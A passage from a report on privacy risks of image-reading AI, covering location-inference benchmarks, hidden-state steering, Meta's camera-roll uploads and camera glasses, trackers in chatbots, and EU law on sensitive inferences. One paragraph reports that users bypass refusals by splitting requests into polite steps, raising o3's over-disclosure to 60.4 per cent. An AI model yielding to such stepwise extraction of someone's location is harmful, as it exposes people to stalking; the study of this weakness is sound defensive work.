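Some models seemed better at identifying the appropriate level of detail than at keeping to it in their answers. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a summary of the annotators' guidelines and asked it to choose the appropriate level from a list, it was right 64.7 per cent of the time. When it answered the location question freely, it was right 45.3 per cent of the time. Part of the gap must come from the guidelines, which it had only when choosing from the list. Showing models similar photos with the correct human judgements also helped, but a provider would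 need a large collection of such examples to do this for every upload.

The human judgements are open to dispute too. The researchers' guidelines told annotators to choose no location by default for politically sensitive events, unlawful behaviour and children. In one example, a model was judged to have revealed too much by placing a protest at Ukraine's parliament in Kyiv. Anyone who knows the building could recognise it, so a refusal would protect the demonstrators only from people who don't know it. The exact percentages may also no longer apply, because the models in the table are from 2025 and their makers have since released newer ones.

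Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, used the same benchmark to look for the missing judgement inside four small open models. Just before a model began its answer, they recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the image and question at one stage of processing. A weighted sum of those numbers predicted the appropriate level for 54 to 59 per cent of the photos, while the models' own answers matched it for only 28 to 47 per cent.

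This suggested that developers could use the signal to correct the answer. In their method, software first reads the hidden state and decides whether the model should decline, name the city or country, or give the exact place. To make the model more cautious, it then changes the hidden state h as the model writes each piece of the answer:

h′ = h + α · v.

Here v is the average hidden state for answers that withheld the location minus the average for answers that named a city or country, and α sets the strength of the change. A different v makes the model's answers more specific for landmarks. If the city or country is the right level of detail, the software makes no change.

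The method worked better than a written privacy policy in the system instructions. With the policy, the share of photos for which Llama 3.2 11B revealed too much fell from 40.7 to 23.9 per cent, but the share for which it revealed too little rose from 20.6 to 40.7 per cent. The model withheld more without getting better at distinguishing what to withhold, and its overall accuracy fell from 38.7 to 35.4 per cent. The policy had little effect on Qwen3.5-4B.

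Changing Llama's hidden states raised its accuracy to 54.3 per cent, while further training raised it to 60.5 per cent. Training also did more to prevent the most serious mistakes, in which Llama gave a location when it should have declined. The trained version did this in 26.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 53.1 per cent for the version with altered hidden states. A provider can adjust Chen and colleagues' hidden-state method without retraining the model, but it would need to work much better before anyone relied on it to hide the location of a home.

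### Facts outside the picture

Better judgement about images would not solve every case, because the harm may depend on something the image doesn't show. A woman looking for her childhood home and a man looking for the wife who left him could upload the same photo of a house and type the same question. If the model has no other information, it can't help the woman and refuse the man. Asking for a reason might deter a few people, but the man can invent one.

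Refusing all such requests would protect the wife but also block many legitimate uses. Privacy International is mainly concerned with the risks of geolocation, but it lists investigative journalism among the possible benefits. A sensible compromise might be to limit answers about private homes to the city and give more detail about public places. The woman, who probably knows which city she grew up in, would lose some help.

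Users can also get around refusals by rewording a request, splitting it into smaller ones or disguising its purpose. When Yang and colleagues tried one openly manipulative method, o3 revealed too much for only 10.6 per cent of the photos, a lower rate than with the simple question. When they asked in ordinary steps, it did so for 60.4 per cent. Refusal training may have taught the model to recognise an obvious attack but not a series of polite questions with the same aim.

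A person who gets a refusal can turn to another tool. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the system instructions and filters, or train the model to stop refusing. Face search services such as PimEyes and Clearview AI match a face with pictures from the internet. OpenAI said in 2023 that its own technology did not do this. Refusals by the big assistants still help protect location privacy, because open models have been worse at inferring locations, as the VeilLens tests showed.

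The provider keeps its copy of the photo whether or not the assistant answers. In its guide, Anthropic tells developers that they can't delete images they have sent to Claude, except those uploaded through a separate file service, and refers them to its retention rules. When the assistant refuses, the provider may also learn that this user wanted to know where the woman in the picture lives.

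## Limits on use: Meta's camera-roll uploads and camera glasses

Once a company holds a photo, the user has to rely on the company's promises about how it will use the photo. Such promises are harder to rely on with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because it earns most of its money from targeted advertising and trains its own AI models. Meta also receives pictures that nobody posted, from phone galleries and camera glasses.

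### Photos that nobody posted

In June 2025 some Facebook users saw a new pop-up when they started a Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta asked them to allow "cloud processing" so that Facebook could suggest collages, recaps and AI-restyled versions of pictures on their phones. In the wording AppleInsider quotes, Meta would select photos and videos based on details such as time, location and theme, and upload them "on an ongoing basis". Users who tapped "Allow" also accepted Meta's AI terms, which let the company analyse faces, dates and objects in the pictures, according to Security Affairs' *Facebook wants access to your camera roll for AI photo edits*.

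It is unclear how many photos this involves. Tom's Guide, in *A new Facebook feature could secretly be scanning your phone's camera roll*, understood that the feature used images from the last 30 days, while N.C. Cooperative Extension, in *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll?*, warns that the app uploads everything on the device. Meta's word "select" suggests a smaller number, but its pop-up gave no maximum.

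Meta launched the camera-roll feature in the United States and Canada in October 2025, according to ETCentric's *Meta AI Wants to Parse Your Camera Roll to Suggest Styling* (2025), and in the EU and the UK in April 2026. In all these places, Meta describes it as opt-in. In its European announcement, *Now Rolling Out* (2026), Meta promises not to use camera-roll photos for ad targeting. It also promises not to use them to improve its AI unless the user publishes them or shares them with an AI feature such as the Meta AI assistant. The announcement gives no retention period.

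Meta's position on training has changed since the first test. In June 2025, Meta told The Verge that it was not currently training on photos uploaded from camera rolls but would not say whether it might do so later, according to a copy of the article on Storyfa. By the North American launch, it had ruled out training unless users edited the photos with AI tools or shared them, PPC Land reports. This is a real commitment, but the exception covers what the feature encourages people to do. Someone who accepts a suggested collage and posts it loses this protection for the photos in it.

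The promise about advertising has a similar gap. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to choose the ads and posts they see, although it left out the EU and the UK at first (Meta, 2025). Meta promises not to target ads with a kitchen photo in an American user's camera roll, but if the user asks Meta AI about the prescription in the photo, the conversation falls under the December policy.

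Data minimisation also does little to limit a feature with such a broad purpose, because most inferences about family life are relevant to it. To suggest a recipe, software needs to identify only the aubergines, but to suggest a birthday collage, it has to work out that there was a birthday, whose it was and which people belong in the pictures.

### The Italian fine

Facebook has a second, older setting, "Get camera roll suggestions when you're browsing Facebook". According to PhoneArena, it uses basic information such as which videos the user has marked as favourites and when they took their photos. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Meta €805 million over this setting on Android phones. Bradbury (2026) explains in *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* that the setting had been available since 2023 and was on by default. Facebook asked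 for access to photos once for several features together, and its notice mentioned only enabling "other features".

The regulator tested the app on Android 14 and found that the suggestions became active as soon as a user granted the phone permission. Meta replied that the app processed recent photos and basic metadata entirely on the phone. It also argued that users had to grant permission first and could withdraw it.

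*What Did the Photo Permission Open?* (The Watcher's Archive, 2026), a summary of the decision, notes that the investigation did not establish that Facebook sent gallery photos to Meta or trained AI on them. The case did not cover cloud processing. Meta was therefore fined for obtaining access without proper consent, and the decision does not settle whether it has kept its promises about the photos it uploads. Meta has 60 days from formal notification to switch the older feature off by default and ask for consent separately, including from existing users.

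### What the glasses send to Meta

Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Ordinary photos and videos go to the owner's phone. If the owner asks Meta AI about something they are looking at, the glasses take a picture and Meta's servers analyse it. Some other features, such as sending a photo by voice command, also use Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, the company automatically deletes these files from its cloud after 30 days, and owners can turn cloud processing off.

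The glasses' default settings favour data collection. In April 2025 Meta told owners that the assistant's use of the camera would stay enabled unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. Meta also removed the option to opt out of having voice recordings stored, although owners could still delete them one by one. Photos from the glasses end up in the phone's gallery, so Facebook could also select them for cloud processing if the owner has allowed that feature.

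On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers labelling data for Meta's AI at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, Kenya, were viewing recordings from the glasses. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker told the newspapers. WeeTracker's *Meta's Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) lists scenes of people undressing, using the toilet, having sex and entering credit card details. The contractors also reviewed audio, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*.

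Accounts differ on how much choice the owners had. Fortune (2026) reports that the recordings came from people who had opted into sharing data for AI training. WeeTracker repeats the investigation's claim that owners cannot turn off the AI feature that collects the data. Both may be partly right if owners can refuse to share extra data but cannot use the assistant without sending Meta what the camera captures. In either case, a partner who was recorded walking through the bedroom had no choice about it.

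Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Ending the contract removed one group of reviewers, but it does not show that Meta stopped human review. The lawyers who brought a US lawsuit over the glasses have since added bystanders to their complaint, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

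### Recognising faces

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put an unused face-recognition system, NameTag, into the glasses' companion app. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a blog post based on that report, describes how NameTag would have worked. The app would turn a face from the camera into a biometric signature (a list of numbers) and compare it with signatures stored on the phone. If one matched, the wearer would see a name.

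Meta had added the parts in routine updates since January, and more than 50 million phones had the app. The company called the work "purely exploratory" and removed the code on 5 June, a day after the report. In *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) credits public pressure for the removal. Governments remained worried. In September, Norway was considering restrictions on the glasses because of new face-recognition features, according to *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026).

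NameTag would have matched faces on the phone, which protects the wearer's data from Meta but doesn't protect bystanders from the wearer. Who it could identify would have depended on whose face signatures Meta stored there. If Meta stored only those of the wearer's friends, NameTag would have resembled the tool that blind users wanted from Be My Eyes. With a larger collection, it could have named strangers.

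People can already use Meta's glasses to identify strangers without NameTag. In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from the glasses to a computer. Their software sent the faces to the face search service PimEyes and used a language model to extract names from the web pages PimEyes found. It then looked up details such as home addresses in public databases. Meta could not have prevented this by withholding NameTag, because the glasses supplied only the video.

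### How regulators responded

On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses* (EDPB, 2026). The Board accepts that EU data protection law usually does not apply to a wearer who shares a clip only with a friend or relative. But it says the law does apply to a company that analyses the camera feed to answer the wearer's question, and that the company should not leave it to wearers to inform the people around them.

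Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that national authorities and campaigners have gone further. After examining six models, the Dutch regulator advised consumers on 19 November not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. A week later Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November, arguing that buyers did not learn that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.

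US senators asked Meta in October to explain how it was dealing with the privacy risks of its AI glasses, according to *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026).

### What video adds

A photo of a kitchen counter shows only what is in the frame, but camera glasses worn while cooking record wherever the wearer's head turns. They can capture the fridge from the front, where a school's letterhead is readable, and a prescription from the side that shows the name. A tram stop hidden by a passing van in one frame may be visible in the next.

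The sound also contains clues. A tram announcement can reveal the stop, and a parent calling upstairs can reveal a child's name. The EDPB points out that some glasses have microphones good enough to record background conversations that the wearer is not part of. Tools that repaint signs would not remove any of these clues.

Repeated recordings also show routines. One clip of a woman at a tram stop reveals little about her, but clips from five mornings show when she leaves home, and an evening clip may show where she goes after work. No wearer has to follow her, because a company could in principle combine recordings made without her consent by many people who pass her.

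Zhang, Li and colleagues showed that models can profile people from published video clips, but hours of recording by a stranger are quite different from those clips. GeoTrace, VeilLens and Priva-See all used still images.

Extra viewpoints probably help attackers too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attackers located unprotected scenes more often when they could combine three neighbouring photos, although part of the difference may be due to a second model and a different choice of photos.

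Video is also much harder to edit. A five-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 9,000 frames. At two minutes per frame, the diffusion method would take 12.5 days, and it would still have to keep each false detail consistent across frames.

### Recording lights

Since bystanders can't edit the file, some measures are meant to protect them at the moment of recording. Meta's glasses have a small white light that comes on when they take a photo or video. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65 per cent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

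Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that conditions around the wearer can make the light impossible to see. Owners can also tamper with it. The glasses do not record if something covers the light, but 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it for about $60 a pair.

The EDPB wants smart glasses to signal recording with bright lights, sounds or spoken cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. A sound would reach people who are looking the other way, though it could annoy blind wearers who use the camera all day. But even a perfect signal would show bystanders only that the camera is recording, not whether Meta will receive a copy. They would still have to walk away or ask a stranger to delete the clip.

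Some places don't allow the glasses. The G7 data protection authorities (2026) mention exam rooms and courtrooms, and the Dutch regulator recommends house rules for other venues. Such rules don't require bystanders to do anything, but staff have to recognise the glasses, which HateAid's figures suggest is difficult.

### Blurring faces and keeping fewer frames

Glasses or a phone could detect faces and blur them before any image leaves the device. This would make it harder for reviewers or a face search service to identify bystanders, but it depends on the detector finding every face. Suppose the detector finds a face in 95 per cent of frames and a passer-by appears in 60 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one frame shows the face unblurred is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Software can do better by tracking the person from frame to frame and blurring the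 face where the detector missed it.

Covering a face with a solid block removes more information than lightly blurring it, but makes the video look somewhat worse. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated faces, and the networks could often recognise people from a known group.

Hiding the face also leaves other attributes exposed. Tömekçe and colleagues found that GPT-4V could infer them almost as well when no part of a person was visible. A routine can even identify someone, because there may be only one person who regularly takes a particular train, uses a particular gym and has a child at a particular school.

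Another measure is to keep only the frames a task requires. If a wearer asks what a menu says, the glasses could send one sharp picture of the menu and discard the other frames. Suppose a street sign is readable for three seconds of a ten-minute walk. A single random frame has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing it, whereas sampling one frame per second, Gemini's default, would catch it about three times. A single frame also has no sound and cannot show the wearer's routine.

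But the device selects the frame that best answers the question, so if someone asks "where am I?", it will send the frame with the sign. Selection also helps little if the device sends a new frame every few seconds, as it must for an assistant that comments on the surroundings throughout the day. It works best for short, specific requests. The device could also crop the selected frame, so that Meta would receive the menu but not the couple at the next table.

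### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep

Other providers' rules matter just as much to people who upload photos one at a time. The table compares the rules for personal accounts as of the end of 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours if the user turns activity storage off | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days; up to five years for data the user allows in training |
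| Training | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, for a sample of uploads while activity storage is on | If the user allows it |
| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors, for example to investigate abuse | Reviewers see some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years | Mainly chats flagged for safety and those sent as feedback |

Claude users who refused to let their data be used for training had it stored on the back end for a much shorter time than those who agreed. In Gemini, deleting a chat did not delete any copy Google had already selected for human review, although Google separated such copies from the user's account. That separation does little to protect someone whose name is visible on a prescription in a photo.

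Companies can also change the rules. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. It then began asking for permission, with the switch already set to "on". Google began using a sample of uploaded files and photos in September 2025. Business customers usually get stricter terms, so an employee's photo may have better protection at work than at home.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data, though it can't force the provider to hand over photos it never received. From May to September 2025, a US court order required OpenAI to preserve chats that many ChatGPT users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI didn't choose to break its promise, but users who had counted on deletion within 30 days did not get it.

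### When trackers receive the conversation

Promises about training and retention cover what the provider does with a photo. Trackers, the code that websites and apps use to measure visits and advertising, can also send information from the conversation to other companies. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, September 2026) examined nine conversational AI services. The researchers, all but one from the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, inspected the code and recorded the data that the websites and Android apps sent.

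All nine services contained at least one outside advertising or tracking tool, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to such companies. They often also sent a persistent identifier, which lets the recipient link the material to a particular user.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of AI chat websites, explains how this can happen by accident. Many assistants give each conversation a short title summarising it, which the website also uses as the page title. Trackers routinely collect page titles, because on a news site or in a shop these reveal only which page someone visited. If a user uploads the kitchen photo and asks about the tablets, the title might be "Epilepsy medication schedule". The tracker then receives the most sensitive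 inference without receiving the picture. The study also found that many of the platforms leaked users' registration e-mail addresses.

Some services were even more exposed. Oliveira and colleagues found that several gave conversations permanent web addresses without access controls, so a tracker that received the address could access the whole conversation. A screenshot could also contain the uploaded photo.

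Refusing non-essential cookies helped, because some trackers became active only after the user accepted them. But a user who never saw the trackers could not have known what that choice would affect. Advertising may also give providers more reason to install trackers. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI began an advertising trial with Criteo for free ChatGPT users in the United States in early 2026.

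Providers could prevent much of this leakage by using a neutral page title such as "Chat" and keeping trackers off conversation pages. Neither change would affect the assistant's answers. The researchers reported their findings to the companies and European regulators.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test what happens on a user's own device. They found NameTag by examining Meta's app, and Oliveira and colleagues found the trackers by recording data as it left the browser or phone. A researcher could similarly check how often Facebook uploads photos and roughly how much data it sends, even if the contents are encrypted.

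None of these methods reveals what a company does with a photo on its servers. The public learned about the Kenyan reviewers because workers talked to journalists. Theresia Crone, a German activist and law student, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove" that a company has used someone's data for AI training. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* (EFF), a guide for the public, describes the data flows of AI tools as very hard to track.

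Someone could test whether a company trains on uploaded pictures by uploading one of an invented person with an unusual name and address, then asking later models about that name. If a model gave the address, and the picture had never been anywhere else, that would be strong evidence of training. Failing to get the address would be much weaker evidence that the company had not trained on the picture, because models do not memorise most of what they learn from. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of repeating the details of each planted picture it trained on, someone who planted 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none (0.99^100), even if the company had trained on all of them.

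Confidential computing offers better evidence, because a phone can check which program will handle a photo before sending it. Meta's announcement mentions no such check for its promises about the camera roll. Regulators can demand documents and inspect systems, but the Garante's investigation took 16 months and did not settle the question of training.

The groups in the Amsterdam case would face the same difficulty if the court barred Meta from training on recordings of people in the Netherlands. To check compliance, an inspector would need Meta's records of which images went into each training set and a way to tell which strangers in those images were in the Netherlands at the time.

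## European data protection law applied to inferences from images

Companies can change their own promises about photos, but in the European Union they must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 2018, and regulators can fine companies up to 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking its main rules.

Suppose someone photographs a friend's living room and asks a chatbot how to make it look brighter. The photo shows no people, only a sofa, a dark bookcase, a box of insulin pens on a side table and an Orthodox icon on the wall. A vision-language model could infer that the friend has diabetes and belongs to an Orthodox church, although neither fact helps answer the question.

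### Who is responsible for the photo

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about a person whom someone can identify. A photo of a friend's empty room with a box of insulin in it can qualify, because the box may show her name or the user may mention it in the chat. Even without her name, the photo is personal data if anyone could identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the technology available at the time. As models get better at matching a room and the view from its window to an address, more photos of empty rooms therefore become personal data.

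The user probably has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had gone beyond the exemption by writing about her colleagues on a public web page. In 2014 it ruled the same about a home security camera that also filmed the street. But asking for decorating advice is a private activity, and sending a photo to one company does not publish it. The answer would change if the user were an interior designer working for a client, or posted the picture publicly.

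The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the tool. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The provider of a consumer chatbot is a controller because it chooses the model, the storage period and whether to train on uploads. If the designer used a business account, the design firm would usually be the controller, and the provider would have to follow the firm's instructions.

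Only the company has legal duties towards the friend, and it does not know she exists. A controller that gets a person's data from someone else must normally inform that person, unless this would take disproportionate effort, and it need not identify her just to comply. In practice, the friend will learn about the upload only if the user tells her.

### What the provider may do with it

The provider needs a legal basis for each purpose. For the user's data it can rely on its contract with the user, but the friend has no such contract, so the most plausible basis for her data is "legitimate interests". In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the CJEU set out the three conditions for this basis. The provider must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the person's interests must not outweigh it. Using the photo once, to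 suggest curtains, would probably meet these conditions if the photo held nothing sensitive.

Training a model on the photo is harder to justify. It has to satisfy purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b), and Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Most of them count against training here. The link between decorating advice and training is loose, the friend has no relationship with the provider, the picture contains clues to her health and religion, and a model might in rare cases repeat details about her. The provider could improve its position on the fifth factor, safeguards, by removing names and blurring labels before training.

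However, a provider can avoid the compatibility test by announcing training as one of its purposes from the start. Training then needs its own legal basis. In C-252/21 the CJEU accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh those of Facebook's users, because Meta combined so much data and users could hardly expect it to. The friend in the example would have even less reason to expect such processing, since she never opened the app.

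Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), has to apply to inferences separately from objects, as the icon shows. A decorator may well need to know that a small gilded picture hangs on the left wall, and might suggest a lamp above it, but nobody needs the conclusion that the friend is Orthodox. If the assistant remembers facts between chats, it could save that the user likes warm colours without saving anything about the friend's faith or her insulin.

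Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires controllers to build these principles into their systems. How much a controller has to do depends on the available technology, the cost and the risks, and the duties continue while the system is running. The EDPB's guidelines on the article, adopted in final form in 2020, advise companies to avoid personal data altogether where the purpose allows. Under the guidelines, measures must also work in practice. One of the examples is an online bookshop that removes unnecessary questions from its order form. For photos, the chatbot's app could offer a crop tool, blur small text before the upload and delete the picture after answering. Blurring would hide the name on the insulin box, but the box itself would still be visible.

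The "by default" rule in Article 25 covers the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. A regulator could argue that a provider breaks this rule if the setting that allows training on users' photos is on by default. The provider could reply that training is a separate purpose for which it needs many photos. Article 25 does not settle which purposes a provider may choose, so the dispute depends on whether the provider has a legal basis for training.

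The CJEU set a firmer limit for advertising in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (C-446/21, 2024). It held that data minimisation prevents a company from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type". Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook showed him adverts aimed at gay people although, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*, he had never shared information about his sexuality on the platform. The Court added that Schrems's public remark about his orientation did not allow Meta to use other data about it. Meta told the BBC that it does not use sensitive data to personalise adverts.

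The same rule would stop a chatbot provider from putting every uploaded photo into an advertising profile indefinitely. The Court did not set a maximum period or list the types of data a company must leave out. A provider that used only the last few months of photos, and only to detect an interest in furniture, could argue that it complied.

### When an inference counts as sensitive data

The GDPR is much stricter about some kinds of information. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans processing data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The two most relevant exceptions here are the person's explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly" made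 public. The friend has not consented, and the CJEU held in C-252/21 that only she can make her data public for the purposes of this exception. If the living-room photo counts as sensitive, the provider may have no lawful way to process it for any purpose, including suggesting curtains.

Whether data count as sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR depends partly on how the Court treats indirect evidence. The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of each official's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce from it whether the official was gay or straight. The Court held that Article 9 covers data which reveal a sensitive trait through "comparison or deduction", because its ban would otherwise lose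 much of its effect. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's commentary, called this a very broad reading of the GDPR.

C-252/21 extended the principle. Meta collected data about people's visits to other websites, some of which could point to their health, politics or sexuality. The CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the company is looking for sensitive information, and whether or not the information is correct. The ban would therefore cover an inference that someone is religious because a photo shows an icon in their home, even if they are not religious and bought it at a flea market. The ban also protects people who do not use the service. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This describes photos well, since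 a single file can show both insulin and a sofa.

In *Lindenapotheke*, decided in October 2024, a competitor sued a German pharmacist over the data that customers entered when they ordered non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that these were health data. It was enough that the customer would probably use the medicine, even though it might be for someone else. A photo of a living room with a box of insulin in it supports a similar inference about whoever lives there.

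Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, states however that organisations do not automatically process sensitive data when they process photographs. This helps the provider less than it first appears to, because the recital's reasoning concerns faces and doesn't address insulin or icons. According to the legal guide *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a photo contains biometric data only once someone processes it by specific technical means that can uniquely identify a person, such as software that turns a face into a template for matching. An ordinary portrait in a photo album is therefore not biometric data.

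### Whether the possibility of an inference is enough

The Court has not settled how likely an inference must be for data to count as sensitive, or whether someone has to draw it. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticises C-252/21 for giving little guidance on this. The Court said that website visits may reveal sensitive information, but left the German court to decide whether they did.

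An invented example shows how much context matters. Suppose 60 per cent of Orthodox households display an icon and 2 per cent of other households do. In a district where 20 per cent of households are Orthodox, an icon raises the probability that a household is Orthodox to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.016), or about 88 per cent. Where only 1 per cent are Orthodox, the same icon raises it to about 23 per cent. *Lindenapotheke* suggests that 88 per cent would be enough, but it is less clear that 23 per cent would be. A provider that does not know where the photo was taken cannot calculate the probability.

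The argument for a strict reading is that Article 9 exists to prevent harm before it happens. Once the photo is on a server, a new model or a new owner of the company could draw the inference at any time. A company could also too easily claim that it had never drawn the inference. Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General who advised the Court in C-252/21, rejected a related argument for a narrower reading. He doubted that it was relevant, or always possible, to separate people who are merely interested in a topic from people who belong to the group, as JD Supra reports. On that view, someone who hangs an icon because she likes Byzantine art would be protected too.

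The objection to treating photos as sensitive whenever they allow a sensitive inference is that almost every photo of daily life would qualify. Glasses indicate poor eyesight, and a wedding picture usually indicates sexual orientation. Photo storage, video calls and search engines would need explicit consent from everyone whose belongings appear, which nobody could collect. The EDPB took a more practical approach in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras. It regarded footage of a person in a wheelchair as sensitive only once someone used it to deduce something about health. That approach is hard to reconcile with the Court's later statement that the company's aim does not matter.

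In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took another approach when it rejected a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It held that the ban on processing sensitive data about third parties takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. It took this rule from a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines, which cannot check every web page in advance either. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, and the CJEU has not approved the comparison with search engines. The rule would do little for the friend, who cannot ask a company to remove a photo she does not know about.

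A middle position would be to apply Article 9 once the system states, stores or acts on the inference, whether or not anyone asked for it. The ban would apply if the chatbot advised moving the insulin away from the radiator "because of your friend's diabetes", but not if it discussed only curtains and the provider then deleted the photo. This position fits the Court's view that intention is irrelevant. However, an embedding may hold a sensitive fact that no one has yet extracted, so a provider that stored embeddings could not be sure whether the ban applied.

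### The AI Act covers faces, not bookshelves

A ban in the EU's AI Act, a separate law, seems to address the problem directly. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

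A company that sold software for guessing people's religion from their faces would break this rule. If the software analysed their bookshelves instead, the rule would not apply, because a bookshelf is not a physical or behavioural characteristic of a person. The icon and the insulin fall outside the ban for the same reason. The insulin would fall outside it anyway, because health is not on the list of traits.

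The distinction has a rationale, since people cannot change their faces or leave them at home, and guesses about religion from facial features have little scientific basis. A government could also apply such a system to everyone who walks past a camera. But an accurate guess from a person's bookshelf may be worse for her than a poor guess from her face. The ban also leaves out much of what models can do with images, because they hardly need a visible person to infer private attributes.

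The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation may not cover every inference from a face. The definition refers to systems whose purpose is to assign people to categories, which is not the specific purpose of a general chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot at home to guess a stranger's religion also isn't a "deployer" under the Act, because that term excludes personal, non-professional use. Other provisions ban building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and restrict live face recognition by the police, but they protect people more from being recognised than from being profiled.

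Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not close this gap. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the member states gave the amendments final approval in June. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments delay some duties, ease others for smaller organisations, and extend the restrictions on harmful uses to intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

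### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. The right to move data to another service, for example, covers only data the person has provided. The right to correct errors is hard to use against a prediction, such as that someone will fall ill, because few people can prove it wrong.

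In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the CJEU held that the legal analysis in an applicant's file was not personal data, even though the facts in it were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were personal data, but that a candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers. From these cases, Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that the Court saw data protection law as a way to control the inputs to an assessment, and left the fairness of the assessment itself to other laws.

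"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and how accurate and reliable the method is. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. A company that wanted to guess religion from decorating photos in order to sell adverts would struggle to show that the photos are an acceptable basis for the inference.

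The case law has since weakened part of the argument. In C-184/20 and C-252/21, the CJEU applied the GDPR's strictest rule to deduced traits, so an inference about health or religion may now be better protected than the ordinary photo it came from. In 2023 the court also ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. In February 2025 it held that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how such a decision was made.

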